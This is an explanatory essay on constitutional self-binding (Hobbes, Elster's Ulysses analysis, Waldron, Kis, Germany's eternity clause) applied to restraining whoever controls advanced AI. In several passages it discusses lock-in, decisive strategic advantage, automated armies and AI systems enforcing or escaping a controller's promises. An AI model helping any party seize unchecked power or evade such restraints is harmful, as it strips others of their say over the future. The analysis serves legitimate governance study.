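# Constitutional precommitment and entrenchment clauses as models for binding those who control advanced AI

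## The promise to decide later, and why constitutions are offered as a model for keeping it

Constitutional precommitment is the use of a constitution to prevent those who later hold power from making certain decisions. Its best-known instruments are entrenchment clauses, which make some rules harder to change than ordinary law and in a few countries forbid any change. Lawyers and political scientists study these clauses mainly as protections for a democracy against its own elected government. Some writers on advanced artificial intelligence hope that the controller of the first very powerful AI systems (the person, company, government or coalition that can direct those systems and decide on changes to them) will leave the largest questions about the future open for humanity to settle later. They look to entrenchment clauses for ways to hold a controller to a promise to do so.

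### A small target first

*Deferral* means settling only minimal goals for the first transformative AI systems and leaving contested questions of value to later deliberation. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes an explicit version proposed by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. It is an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In Yudkowsky's proposal, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think through every argument and understood themselves perfectly. It would leave things alone where people would still disagree. Yudkowsky intends this goal for a second AI. The first should be a "Task AGI", an artificial general intelligence (a machine that can do most of the mental work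 people do) that carries out some limited act to get the world out of immediate danger. The members of the project would agree beforehand to build the second AI next.

One reason for that order is that an AI pursuing an open-ended mission by itself is harder to make safe than one that does bounded jobs on request. Even a phrase such as "know more" depends on value judgements that someone would have to teach the AI. Arbital calls success on the first try improbable and advises the more modest target if AGI is twenty years away or less. Another reason is the risk of choosing the wrong goal. If the ancient Greeks had programmed a superintelligence, they might have told it to maximise glorious deaths in battle, and a hasty definition of liberal democratic values could look just as bad a million years from now.

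Deferral is also politically attractive, because people who can't agree on an answer can often agree on a method for finding one. Two physicists who dispute the mass of the electron would both reject a compromise figure, but both might accept a machine that weighs the evidence by sound rules of probability. Arbital adds that they will accept it more easily before the machine has announced a result. But while such an agreement is easiest to make when nobody knows who will lose by it, people will be tempted to abandon it once they find out.

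*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a plainer proposal. The first AGIs would do what the humans in charge tell them and check back before doing anything consequential, much as a good employee does. People could then switch the AGIs on before solving ethics, and make near-term improvements that are easy to agree on while they work on ethics in a "long reflection".

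The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have promoted that last idea. *For A Deep Reflection* opens with a passage from Ord's book *The Precipice* in which humanity first reaches existential security, a condition in which its long-term potential is no longer at risk, and then takes its time to consider which future it wants. *Long reflection*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several proposed lengths for this period: centuries or more (Ord), perhaps tens of thousands of years (Greaves and colleagues), thousands or millions of years (Dai) and perhaps a million years (MacAskill). For comparison, the United States Constitution has been in force since 1789. AI advisers might speed up the thinking a great deal, and the promise would then not have to last as long.

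*Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill's essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, widens the idea. A viatopia is an intermediate condition from which a society is well placed to reach one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. The long reflection is one form it could take. MacAskill argues against choosing an end-state now because utopias, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, have tended to look dystopian to later generations. He also thinks solving urgent problems one by one is inadequate, since a society that faces many at once needs some way to rank them. He would aim instead for conditions that are useful on almost any view of the good, such as low catastrophic risk, a wide range of open options and collective debate in which better arguments win over time. The last item on his provisional list is enough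 stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements, which in constitutional terms is entrenchment.

Some matters cannot wait for the reflection. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that people can leave some problems to later, better AI systems, but that others, such as agreeing to share power after AGI, arise too early or can be solved only in advance. People have to work on these before AI-driven research starts to compress decades of progress into years. Anyone who defers the question of values therefore still has to settle, quite soon, who will hold power while that question stays open.

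### A controller free to change course

The objection to deferral is that those who later control the systems may never begin the deliberation, or may hold it and ignore the result. Arbital's entry acknowledges this difficulty. In its example, Alice, Bob and Carol agree today on what Dennis and Evelyn should do with an AI that does not yet exist. The entry suggests "commitment mechanisms" or checks and balances to keep Dennis and Evelyn on the plan. This assumes that such mechanisms are available and will still work once Dennis and Evelyn have the AI.

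The instruction-following proposal makes this worry more serious. A machine that obeys its principals is easier to correct, but its obedience also means it won't resist a principal who has lost interest in reflection. The essay's author concedes this and thinks the most likely outcome is that "we succeed at technical alignment but fail at societal alignment". Vicious people seem to have been over-represented among past leaders, and they may end up in charge of AGI too. The author hopes that people responsible for something so serious will become wiser, with good advice from their own machines. That may happen, but a commitment device has to work even if it doesn't.

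In the discussion of another LessWrong post, *a problem shared by many different alignment targets*, one participant remarks that the people who build these systems would rather have them serve the builders' goals than everyone's. The reply is that even if an obedient AI succeeds, an autonomous, sovereign one could still be built later. On that view, deferral postpones the dangerous choice and leaves it to whoever is in control by then.

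Who controls advanced AI affects what could restrain them. A company's leadership is subject to the law of some state for as long as that state is stronger than the company. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a company at the technological frontier could conceivably build its own automated army. A government already commands an army and a police force. The restraints on it are mostly domestic (courts, elections, officials who may refuse an order), and AI could weaken several of them at once. The members of a coalition of states or companies can watch one another, an internal check that a single leader lacks. But they can also agree to drop a promise they made to outsiders, and a coalition much stronger than the rest of the world combined could become a de facto world government.

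The promise might also serve either of two purposes: to keep the question open by preventing irreversible decisions until deliberation is over, or to protect other people's share in answering it. A dictator who forbade every irreversible step and then reflected alone for a thousand years would keep the question open but exclude everyone else. Everyone could take part in a worldwide referendum next year, but if it fixed humanity's values for good, it would close the question. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Charbel Raphael covers both purposes in a sketch of principles that any organisation building superintelligence should sign (no irreversible lock-in, distributed power and protected deliberation), though a signature alone gives other people little reason to rely on any of them.

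The promise to decide later has to be believable years before anybody is in a position to break it. *Aligned to whom?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns against proposals that encourage others to race for superintelligence, and mentions the extrapolated wishes of all humankind as a target that avoids giving them that incentive. Rivals who believe that the winner will consult them have less reason to race, but if they suspect a bluff, they have as much reason as before.

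### Terms for promises and for power

*Precommitment* means removing or penalising one's own future options now, so that a later temptation cannot change the outcome. The ancient Athenians tried this when they made it a capital crime to propose renewing their war for the island of Salamis. *Entrenchment* means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules. Formal entrenchment does this through law, as when a constitution requires two thirds of a parliament to approve an amendment. Political entrenchment does it through the interests that support the rule, as when so many voters draw a state pension that no party dares to cut it.

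A *credible commitment* is a promise that others have good reason to expect the promiser to keep. A borrower who pledges a house as security makes a more credible promise to repay than one who only gives his word. Such promises usually depend on an enforcer, meaning a court, army, electorate, rival or other body whose action leaves rule-breakers worse off. But some rules are *self-enforcing*, meaning that those able to break them find it in their interest to keep them, with no higher authority compelling them. Most drivers would keep to their side of the road even without police, because crossing to the other side risks a head-on collision.

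A *balance of power* is a distribution of force and resources in which no actor can override all the others without unacceptable losses. The European great powers after 1815 were roughly in balance, since none could defeat the rest combined. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead so large that its holder can get its way against all others and keep that position. A state would have one if its automated industry and army outgrew those of all other states combined and it could stop them from catching up. *Lock-in* occurs when values or power arrangements become practically impossible to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a regime that keeps a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI model and continually replaces its AI workforce with fresh copies. An actor could in principle hold a decisive strategic advantage without locking anything in, and deferring decisions under a single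 dominant controller depends on the controller showing that restraint.

### Hobbes's argument that a sovereign cannot bind itself

Doubt about such restraint is much older than AI. In the chapter *Of Civill Lawes* in *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that the supreme power in a state cannot be subject to its own laws. The sovereign, whether one man or an assembly, can make and repeal laws, so it can free itself from any law that troubles it. Hobbes reasoned that anyone who can be free whenever he wishes is free already, and so "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound". Jean Bodin had already drawn the same conclusion about princes in *The Six Books of the Commonwealth*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Bodin* dates to 1576.

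Hobbes argues in a later chapter, *Of Those Things that Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution* of a commonwealth, that setting a judge above the sovereign to enforce the law would not solve the problem. A judge with the power to punish the sovereign would be a new sovereign, who would need a third to punish him, "and so continually without end". Subjects also cannot complain that the sovereign broke a contract. In the part of the book titled *Of Common-Wealth*, they covenant with one another to set up a sovereign, who makes no covenant with them and so has none to breach. Hobbes also writes that the bonds by which people oblige themselves take their strength "from fear of some evil consequence upon the rupture", since nothing breaks more easily than a man's word.

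Hobbes did not regret this conclusion, because he believed that limits on supreme power lead to faction and war. But his own examples only partly support the conclusion. He says that kings who gave up part of their power often hoped to take it back when they pleased, but misjudged, because foreign states supported the people who held them to their promises. The Pope backed Thomas Becket against Henry II, and the French backed the barons against King John. Those promises had some force because rivals had their own reasons to intervene. The Athenian law about Salamis had no such rival to enforce it. Solon got round it by pretending to be mad and putting his proposal in verse to a crowd of the same people who had made the law.

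Hobbes's argument assumes that the sovereign can repeal a rule alone, immediately and without penalty. A constitution might be able to make that assumption false. If repeal needs the consent of people who want the rule to stay, or if attempting it exposes the ruler to an enforcer, the ruler can no longer escape a law just by wanting to. Hobbes rejected such arrangements because he thought divided powers destroy each other. In his theory of self-binding, Jon Elster later took up the related question of whether a political community can tie itself down as Ulysses did. A controller of advanced AI may be closer to the position of Hobbes's sovereign than most kings were, because if it can retrain the systems meant to restrain it, it has something very like the power of repeal.

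### Why writers on AI turn to constitutions

Constitutions offer a long record of attempts to hold the strongest actor in a society to a promise, and some of them have lasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that political institutions and religious practices can survive for centuries partly because people can store and copy their key texts unchanged, and that AI might make it possible to copy an entire regime in the same way. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of a longer paper, describes how this could work. Decision-makers would give an AGI the enforcement of a constitution as its goal, together with the power to enforce it. They would keep copies of the AGI in several places and reload the original to check that other AGIs charged with ensuring compliance had not drifted as they learned. MacAskill compares this to summoning the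 ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, two framers of the United States Constitution, and treating their views as decisive in place of the Supreme Court's. Such a constitution could operate indefinitely. It could also protect a tyranny as faithfully as a deliberation, and somebody with the power to set it up would first have to want to. (Anthropic also uses the word "constitution" for the document that describes how its Claude models should behave, which is a separate matter from limits on the company.)

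What a controller's promise can borrow from constitutions depends on why some of them lasted. Well-drafted rules may bind by their own force, in which case people could write some for the controllers of AI and expect them to hold. Or the rules may bind only while courts, voters, soldiers and rivals can punish a breach. If so, a controller with a decisive strategic advantage would be like Hobbes's sovereign, whom no one could hold to a promise, and the wording of its promise would matter less than whether anyone else still had the power to enforce it.

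## Self-binding: what Ulysses had that a political community lacks

In book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses (the Roman name for Odysseus) has to sail past the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear them and survive, so on the advice of the goddess Circe he stops his crew's ears with wax, has the men tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. When the singing starts he begs for release, and the men row on. Writers on constitutions have long used the episode to illustrate what a constitution does for a country.

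Each part of the plan has a separate purpose. Ulysses foresees that his preferences will change, since he wants to live but knows that within earshot he will want to swim to the island even if it kills him. The rope ties him to a mast he cannot move, which stops him from acting on the new preference. The wax protects the crew from the song so that they can keep steering, as Rothwell (2017) explains in a master's thesis in philosophy. Because of the standing order, the crew know which of his instructions to follow.

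In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay adapted from a lecture, the political economist Krzysztof Pelc asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. They know what the song does to people, and Ulysses has told them in advance what he will say under its influence. Officials who must choose between a ruler's old promise and his new order seldom know as much, so they can't easily tell whether he has gone wrong or learned something.

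Spinoza applied the story to government in the seventeenth century. In a passage quoted in the social theorist Jon Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Spinoza argues that a king's ministers obey him when they refuse a command that breaks the fundamental laws, because those laws are the king's own permanent decrees. Ulysses' comrades likewise obeyed him by refusing to untie him when he ordered it, and he thanked them afterwards. Spinoza's king needs only subordinates who refuse such commands, not the higher judge whom Hobbes rejected.

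### Elster's five conditions

Elster had turned the story into a theory in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He wanted to explain how people who know that their will is weak can still act rationally by indirect means. An act counts as binding oneself, on his account, only if it meets five conditions:

1. The person carries out one decision now in order to make it more likely that he will carry out another later. A smoker who forgets her cigarettes at home has not bound herself, even if she smokes less that day.
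2. If the act changes the options open to him later, the new set must not contain all the old ones. Saving money fails this test, because it adds options without removing any.
3. The act must set up a causal process in the outside world. A private resolution to do better does not.
4. The person must find the first act easier than he would have found the later one without it. Ulysses can let his men tie him up quite calmly, but he could not have resisted the song.
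5. He must do something, as opposed to merely failing to do something.

A controller who publishes a promise has trouble meeting the second and third conditions if they can still rewrite every rule and retrain every system that would enforce it. The fourth explains why timing matters so much in proposals for AI, since people probably find it easier to give up a power they do not have yet.

The conditions for self-binding are less strict than the image of Ulysses roped to the mast suggests. A smoker who wants to quit can go for a long walk in the mountains, where there are no cigarettes, or she can tell her friends that she is giving up. If she tells her friends, she can still smoke, but she will face sarcastic comments. Elster thought in 1979 that changing the rewards in this way was one of the two most useful methods in everyday life, along with changing one's own desires, because making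 an act physically impossible is usually too burdensome. A constitution could bind a government in this weaker sense by attaching penalties to a breach, but it would still need people willing and able to impose them, as the smoker needs friends who will notice.

### Passion and time inconsistency

In *Ulises revisitado*, a self-critical essay published in Spanish, Elster gives two main reasons for people to bind themselves. One is passion, which for him includes anger, fear, greed, drunkenness and craving. Passion can distort a person's view of the consequences, as when a drinker persuades himself that he is fit to drive. It can also stop him from thinking about the consequences, or overpower him while he sees them clearly. A heavy enough penalty may work when he misjudges the consequences or is overpowered despite seeing them, but a person who has stopped thinking about them needs a physical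 barrier.

Elster illustrates each remedy with cocaine users. A clinic in Denver let patients write a letter confessing to their drug use, which the clinic would send if a random test found cocaine. One doctor addressed his to the state board of medical examiners and asked it to revoke his licence. Before going to a party where there would be crack, a single mother left the next week's rent and food money with a friend and told her not to return it before Monday, however much she begged.

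The other reason is *time inconsistency*. Here the person stays calm but has no incentive to follow the original plan when the time comes. One cause is the way people discount the future. Orthodox economists assume that a benefit *t* periods away is worth *r*^*t* of its present value, where *r* is a constant below 1. Behavioural psychologists prefer the hyperbolic formula 1/(1 + *kt*), where *k* is a positive constant. Suppose *k* is 1, and someone can choose between £50 on day 10 and £80 on day 11. On day 0 the two sums are worth 50/11 (about 4.5) and 80/12 (about 6.7), so she plans to wait. On day 10 they are worth 50 and 40, so she takes the smaller sum. Under the economists' formula, the ratio between the two values stays constant until the first sum falls due, so her choice would not change.

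Strategic interaction is another cause, and it matters more for AI. In Elster's example, Adam chooses to go left or right, and then Eve makes her own choice. Both do better if they both go left than if they both go right, so Eve promises to go left if Adam does. But once Adam has gone left, Eve gains by going right. Adam foresees this and goes right, Eve does too, and both end up worse off than if she could have convinced him that she would keep her promise.

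A controller that asks its rivals to stop racing, and promises to consult everyone later, is in Eve's position. Once the rivals have stopped, it gains by breaking the promise. A compulsory delay helps against anger or panic, but it doesn't help here, because the controller will want to break the promise just as much afterward.

Elster's general remedy is to remove one's own options or attach a penalty to them. In his example, a firm wants its workers to believe it will lay people off by seniority. Its workers know that in a bad year it will prefer to keep the most productive, so they leave sooner than they otherwise would. The firm can make its promise believable by allowing a union that will enforce it, though the union will also ask for higher wages. An AI controller that wanted others to believe its promises might have to do something equally unwelcome, such as strengthening the people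 who could later stop it.

### Elster's change of mind

In 1979 Elster suggested that an electorate uses periodic elections to protect itself against its own impulsiveness. He later withdrew the suggestion, writing that no electorate had ever done this. If voters lost the power to recall their representatives at will, he wrote, politicians' motives probably explain the loss better than voters' motives do. By 2000 he thought he had underestimated the difference between a person and a society, which he wrote has "neither an ego nor an id". One part of a person can plan ahead and restrain the rest, but no group in a society has a comparable claim to speak for the general interest.

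Elster's mentor, the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, remarked that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only to bind others. The remark influenced Elster, who calls it too extreme but closer to the truth than the idea that constitution-making is essentially self-binding.

His main illustration comes from the French Revolution. In July 1789 Louis XVI massed troops around Versailles, where the constituent assembly was meeting, and in September he ordered a regiment from Flanders to march on Paris. The assembly won the contest, and with that threat in mind, it wrote a constitution in 1791 that forbade the king to bring troops within 30,000 *toises* (about 59 kilometres) of the legislature unless the legislature asked for them or agreed. The king could veto ordinary laws but not the constitution, so the assembly was binding him rather than itself.

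A majority can also bind its opponents. Elster imagines a constituent assembly in which 51% favour strong property rights but expect to lose public support, so they write a rule that only a 67% majority can remove. According to one historian he cites, some framers of the United States Constitution were likewise protecting property against the propertyless majorities they expected in the future.

Seip's rule has exceptions. The Hungarian assembly of 1989–90 created a powerful constitutional court that could strike down parliament's laws, and Elster counts this as an explicit act of self-binding. In 1991, by contrast, Romania's assembly left a way to override its court. In 1992, the Czech parliament barred the government from running the central bank. Since a parliamentary majority usually supplies the government, that majority was to some extent restraining itself.

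### Nothing outside to hold the rope

*Ulysses Rebound*, a doctoral dissertation on constitutional precommitment, calls the two standard objections the "non-bindingness problem" and the "binding-others problem". The first objection is that binding requires something outside whoever is being bound, which an individual can usually find but a society cannot. Someone who inherits a fortune can put it into a certificate that he cannot cash for a year, and the bank will turn him away if he tries. A society's courts, police, army and voters all belong to the society they are supposed to restrain. If enough of them want to break a rule, nobody remains to stop them, and even a clause that forbids its own amendment cannot prevent them from acting outside the constitution.

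Elster allows an exception for international bodies with powers of enforcement, such as the International Monetary Fund, although they can only increase the penalty for a breach. He also warns that tight restraints may backfire. Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped draft the French constitution of 1848, thought it safer to make orderly change easy. He compared the French to madmen whom one should not tie up, in case the restraint enrages them.

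The objection is strongest against a society that acts as one person, and few societies do. If a president wants to stay in office illegally and the army refuses to help him, the army acts as an external restraint on him. But a defender of constitutions who gives this answer is no longer describing self-binding, because one party is restraining another, which is the situation Seip had in mind.

The binding-others objection assumes that in self-binding the same person imposes the constraint and submits to it. Constitution-makers, however, are a particular group at a particular date, and their rules mostly restrain other people, such as a king, a minority or citizens not yet born. Nor can they claim to be a person's sober self restraining that person's later impulses. The authority of their rules therefore cannot come from the consent of the people who must obey them. Thomas Jefferson similarly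 wrote that the earth belongs to the living, and allowed each generation to make a constitution only for itself.

Ronald Dworkin, the American legal philosopher, answered that members of a political community share in its acts, much as a player shares in a team's defeat even if he played well. A citizen today would then be bound by something his own community did. But calling the community his own is a stretch when the act is two centuries old. *Ulysses Rebound* disputes the premise itself, arguing that people often have commitments they never chose.

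A constitution may fail to restrain anyone if nothing outside the society can enforce it. It may also restrain people very effectively and still wrong them, if the framers are binding others rather than themselves. Someone designing limits for an AI controller has to worry about effectiveness first, since a controller who has gained great power over others can hardly complain that it didn't consent to the limits. Later generations living under rules the controller wrote would have a much stronger complaint about consent.

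### Rules that enable, and people who disagree

In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Stephen Holmes (1988) asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people's lives today. According to János Kis's summary in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, Holmes answers that a crowd of individuals cannot decide anything together until they have settled how to decide. If the procedure is always open to challenge, they never get to the substance. Holmes compares constitutions to rules of grammar, which allow people to speak to each other as well as restricting what they can say. Framers who fix a procedure therefore enable later generations to make decisions together.

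This gives people who never consented to a constitution a reason of their own to keep it. How far the argument extends to AI depends on who controls it. A coalition of states needs an agreed procedure before it can act, and its members may keep the rules for that reason, but a single leader whose machines carry out his orders can act without one.

Jeremy Waldron, the legal philosopher who wrote *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998) and *Law and Disagreement* (1999), thinks Holmes is no longer describing what Ulysses did. A procedure leaves open which decisions people will reach with it, whereas Ulysses wanted to rule out one act. Waldron's own objection is that the comparison insults the people who come later. Ulysses loses his mind under the Sirens' spell, but a later majority that wants to change a constitutional right may simply have thought about the matter and reached a different view.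 Real outbreaks of hysteria are brief, and a rule delaying the vote could deal with them.

Waldron also denies that judges resemble Ulysses' crew, who had one definite instruction. Judges have to apply abstract principles to cases nobody foresaw. They are more like a friend who takes a drinker's car keys at his request and must decide for himself at midnight whether to give them back.

*Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights* (2002), a review essay on Waldron's book, traces these objections to his respect for citizens as people who can reason about justice and look beyond their own interests. It quotes his description of political philosophy as "conscientious civic discussion without a deadline", which also fits the long reflection quite well. But somebody has to decide when the reflection has gone on long enough, and people who have thought hard about it may disagree. A rule that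 forbids irreversible steps until the reflection is over will bind people who honestly believe it is over, as well as those who are merely impatient or corrupt.

Kis accepts that later citizens are sane and that judges use their own judgement, and still defends precommitment. He argues that framers only need grounds for thinking that one procedure is more likely than another to produce correct decisions, and need not think themselves wiser than their successors. He tests this on the choice between a representative assembly and direct votes. Condorcet's jury theorem seems to favour direct votes, because if each voter is more likely than not to be right, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of independent voters grows. If each has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. But in a very large electorate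 a single vote hardly ever changes the result, so voters have little reason to inform themselves, and their errors may all lean the same way. Legislators have more time, paid advice and a real chance of affecting the outcome.

Kis adds that Waldron's objections, if they succeeded, would also count against the elected legislatures Waldron defends, since representatives too follow their own judgement and may disagree with most citizens. Waldron can reply that people also disagree about which procedures tend to give correct answers.

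Kis's defence has two weaknesses when applied to an AI controller. He assumes for the sake of argument that all citizens and officials are public-spirited, but people worry about AI controllers because those controllers may not be. A controller with the best AI advisers could also claim that its judgement was the most reliable procedure available. Kis can answer that a self-governing community must also treat its members as equals, but that answer rests on their right to take part and no longer on how likely they are to be correct.

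### Three controllers

Suppose first that the head of a company about to build the most capable AI fears that power will corrupt her. Of all the possible controllers, she most resembles Ulysses, because she foresees a change in herself and acts before it happens. But the Sirens' song stops once the ship has passed, while power may change her permanently, so she might never be glad that she was bound. Elster leaves lasting changes like this out of his essay because he finds no counterpart in constitutions, and refers to a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the story, a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit land and expects his ideals to fade. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, which can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. This may be a better model than Ulysses for a single controller.

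If someone who controls an advanced AI wanted to bind herself as Ulysses did, her crew could include engineers, security staff, directors and the AI systems themselves. They would have to know her original instruction and be able to follow it even when she told them not to. They would also need protection from temptation, as the wax protected Ulysses's rowers from the song. An engineer whose shares will make him immensely rich if she breaks her promise is as tempted as she is. An AI that follows its principal's latest instruction would release her from her promise as soon as she asked. One trained to uphold the earlier instruction would be a better crew member, provided she could not retrain it, just as Ulysses could not replace his rowers halfway past the island.

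Some forms of self-binding need no crew to enforce them. *Ulysses Revisited*, the first part of Elster's 2000 book, mentions that people sometimes shield themselves from knowing about an option. Seneca tells how Julius Caesar, after winning the civil war, found letters to Pompey from men who had opposed Caesar or stayed neutral, and burned them so that he would never be angry with the writers. No one could have made him do it. A controller could likewise delete its files on its opponents, but this would achieve much less than burning the letters did if its systems could quickly compile new files.

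The second controller trusts himself and wants to bind his successors. He is in the position of Elster's 51%, and Ulysses is the wrong model for him. He would need a crew that outlasts him and follows his old instructions over the orders of whoever comes next. MacAskill's proposal to have an AGI enforce a constitution would provide one. Such a crew might enforce his limits very firmly, but the successors could have good reasons to disagree, and Waldron's objection applies fully to them. Limits that begin only when the founder leaves also do nothing to make him keep his own promise to defer, so other people would want to know whether the rules bind him from the first day.

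Rivals force the third controller to accept limits. If it gives way to a threat, it is like Louis XVI, and the rivals are binding it for their own protection. If it offers limits because the rivals will not otherwise stop racing, it is closer to Elster's firm, which lets in a union to make its promise believable. In both cases the rivals are the crew, and they have their own reasons to keep the controller tied up, so they do not have to remember an old order or stay loyal to its former self. They may also release it in exchange for a share of the gains, to the detriment of everyone outside the bargain. And they can hold it only while they can hurt it, so limits it accepted from equals may lapse once it has a decisive strategic advantage.

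## Unamendable clauses: how Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law works

An unamendable clause, or eternity clause, is a constitutional provision that protects its subject matter from any later amendment. It is the constitutional device closest to the rope that bound Ulysses to the mast, because even a unanimous parliament cannot lawfully remove it. The best-known example is Article 79(3) of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, which West Germany adopted as its constitution in 1949 and which has applied to the whole country since reunification in 1990. Its drafters remembered the Weimar Constitution of 1919, which a two-thirds majority could change in any way, and the Enabling Act of 1933, which used that procedure to give Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws.

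### What the clause protects

Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect the division of Germany into *Länder* (federal states, now sixteen), the participation of the Länder "in principle" in making laws, or the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 makes human dignity inviolable, acknowledges human rights and obliges every branch of the state to respect the basic rights listed after it. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state in which all state authority comes from the people. They exercise it through elections and through separate legislative, executive and judicial bodies, which must obey the law.

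Article 79(3) protects the principles of Articles 1 and 20, but not the articles between them, which contain the other basic rights, including free speech, property and asylum. Parliament may cut these rights back by amendment as long as it leaves human dignity and the principles of Article 20 intact. Article 19 forbids any interference with the "essence" of a basic right, but the Federal Constitutional Court, which decides disputes about the Basic Law, has held that this guarantee does not limit constitutional amendments.

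The protection of the Länder is loose too. Parliament could not abolish them all, but it can let some of them merge, as three did in 1952 to form Baden-Württemberg. It could also change how they take part in legislation, which they now do through the Bundesrat, the chamber in which the Land governments vote. Parliament has amended the Basic Law more than sixty times, including to create an army in the 1950s and, in March 2025, to allow up to 500 billion euros of borrowing for infrastructure and climate protection. So a constitution can contain an eternity clause and still change often. Deferral would need a similar arrangement, with only a few matters closed to change.

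### An amendment to abolish elections

Suppose an alliance of parties wants to cancel federal elections and keep its chancellor in office for life. Article 79(1) requires an amendment to change the text of the Basic Law expressly, so the alliance has to state its plan publicly. It then needs the support of two thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, currently 420 of 630 members and 46 of 69 votes.

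If both chambers agree, the bill goes to the Federal President, who certifies laws enacted in accordance with the Basic Law. Presidents have occasionally refused to sign ordinary bills they thought plainly unconstitutional, and a president could refuse this one. If the president signs, the amendment appears in the Federal Law Gazette and takes effect on the date it specifies. Article 79(3) does not stop any of these steps automatically, and the Court can review the amendment only if somebody brings a case.

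Article 94 of the Basic Law gives that right to the Federal Government, to any Land government and to a quarter of the members of the Bundestag, at present 158 people. If the alliance has exactly 420 seats, its 210 opponents are enough to bring a case, but if it has 473 or more, too few opponents remain. Even then, a single Land government that lost the vote in the Bundesrat can go to court, and so can any citizen who claims that the amendment infringes one of his basic rights or his right to vote.

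One of the Court's two Senates would hear the case. Each has eight justices, half elected by the Bundestag and half by the Bundesrat, who serve for twelve years and cannot be re-elected. The justices would compare the amendment with the principle in Article 20 that the people exercise state authority through elections. This would be an easy case, and they would declare the amendment void. Every constitutional body, court and public authority would have to follow the decision.

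The alliance would still have its majority, its ministries and its command of the federal police, while the Court has no troops. If the government defied the Court, officials would have to choose between a minister's order and the judgment. Article 20(4), added in 1968, gives all Germans the right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order when every other remedy has failed, but it provides no means of stopping them.

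A more patient alliance would change the Court first. Article 79(3) does not mention the Court. The Basic Law fixes the number of justices and their terms, but a two-thirds majority could change both. Such a change might violate the principle in Article 20 that the state is subject to law, but if the alliance acted quickly enough, its own appointees would decide whether it did.

### What the Court has done with the clause

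The Court's first major decision on Article 79(3) concerned wiretapping. In 1968 parliament amended Article 10, which protects the privacy of letters and telephone calls. The amendment allowed laws under which the state need not tell people it had monitored them, if the surveillance served to protect the democratic order or the security of the state. Such laws could also replace court review with review by bodies chosen by parliament. The government of Hesse brought a case, and several judges and lawyers from Mannheim filed their own complaints. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's wiretapping judgment (1970), Hesse argued that the amendment violated human dignity, the separation of powers and the principle that legal protection must have no gaps.

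The Court upheld the amendment by five votes to three. The majority held that Article 79(3) exists to stop anyone from abolishing the constitutional order by formally legal means, and that it allows modifications made for good reason. They also read the amendment more narrowly than its wording suggested. According to *Klass and Others v. Germany*, a later judgment of the European Court of Human Rights on the same surveillance law, the German court struck down only the part of the statute that ruled out notifying the person under surveillance even when doing so would no longer endanger the surveillance's purpose.

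The three dissenting justices, Geller, von Schlabrendorff and Rupp (1970), thought the amendment void. Courts often save a doubtful statute by interpreting it to fit the constitution. The dissenters objected to using this method here, because the question was whether the new constitutional text was itself valid, and its wording was clear. According to the German weekly Jungle World, they were the first justices to use a new right to publish separate opinions, and Fabian von Schlabrendorff was one of the few survivors of the plot against Hitler of 20 July 1944.

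The surveillance case of 2004 followed the same course. In 1998 parliament had amended Article 13, on the inviolability of the home, so that the police could bug the homes of people suspected of especially serious crimes. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004*, the Court upheld the amendment but found much of the statute based on it unconstitutional. It held that human dignity protects a core of private life that the state may not enter for any reason, however serious the crime. The police must stop listening when a suspect is alone or with close family, unless something specific suggests that they will talk about a crime. The police must also delete anything they record from that core by accident, and may not use it.

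The amendment's text contains no such limits. The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that parliament need not repeat every constitutional rule when it changes one article. The new text therefore had to be read together with Article 1, and so authorised only surveillance that respects dignity. Two justices, Renate Jaeger and Christine Hohmann-Dennhardt, dissented on much the same ground as the minority of 1970, arguing that the Court should have annulled the amendment instead of upholding it through interpretation.

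In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court considered how far Germany could transfer power to the European Union. The Court's summary of its decision, *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009), states that Article 79(3) bars even a majority large enough to amend the constitution from changing its fundamental principles. Germany could join a European federal state only by adopting a new constitution. The Court allowed the Lisbon Treaty because it did not create such a state. The Court also had no objection to the related constitutional amendment, according to a Bundestag research note, *The judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court on the Treaty of Lisbon* (2009).

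But the Court found that an accompanying statute gave parliament too little say in later transfers of power, and it forbade the government to complete ratification until parliament had corrected the statute. The Court also claimed the power to review European measures for violations of Germany's constitutional identity. Bieber (2009), in *An Association of Sovereign States*, notes that the judges extended the limits that the eternity clause places on European integration, and then found that the treaty had not crossed them.

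The Court has never struck down an amendment under Article 79(3). Besides the amendments of 1968 and 1998, in 1991 it upheld one on expropriations in the former Soviet zone, and in 1996 one restricting asylum. The clause may have worked by deterrence, if parties drop proposals their lawyers expect the Court to reject. Or it may never have been seriously tested, because no two-thirds majority since 1949 has wanted to abolish German democracy. The absence of annulments over seventy-seven years is consistent with both explanations. The clause does affect ordinary politics, since the Court used it, along with Article 1, to narrow what the police could do under amendments it had upheld.

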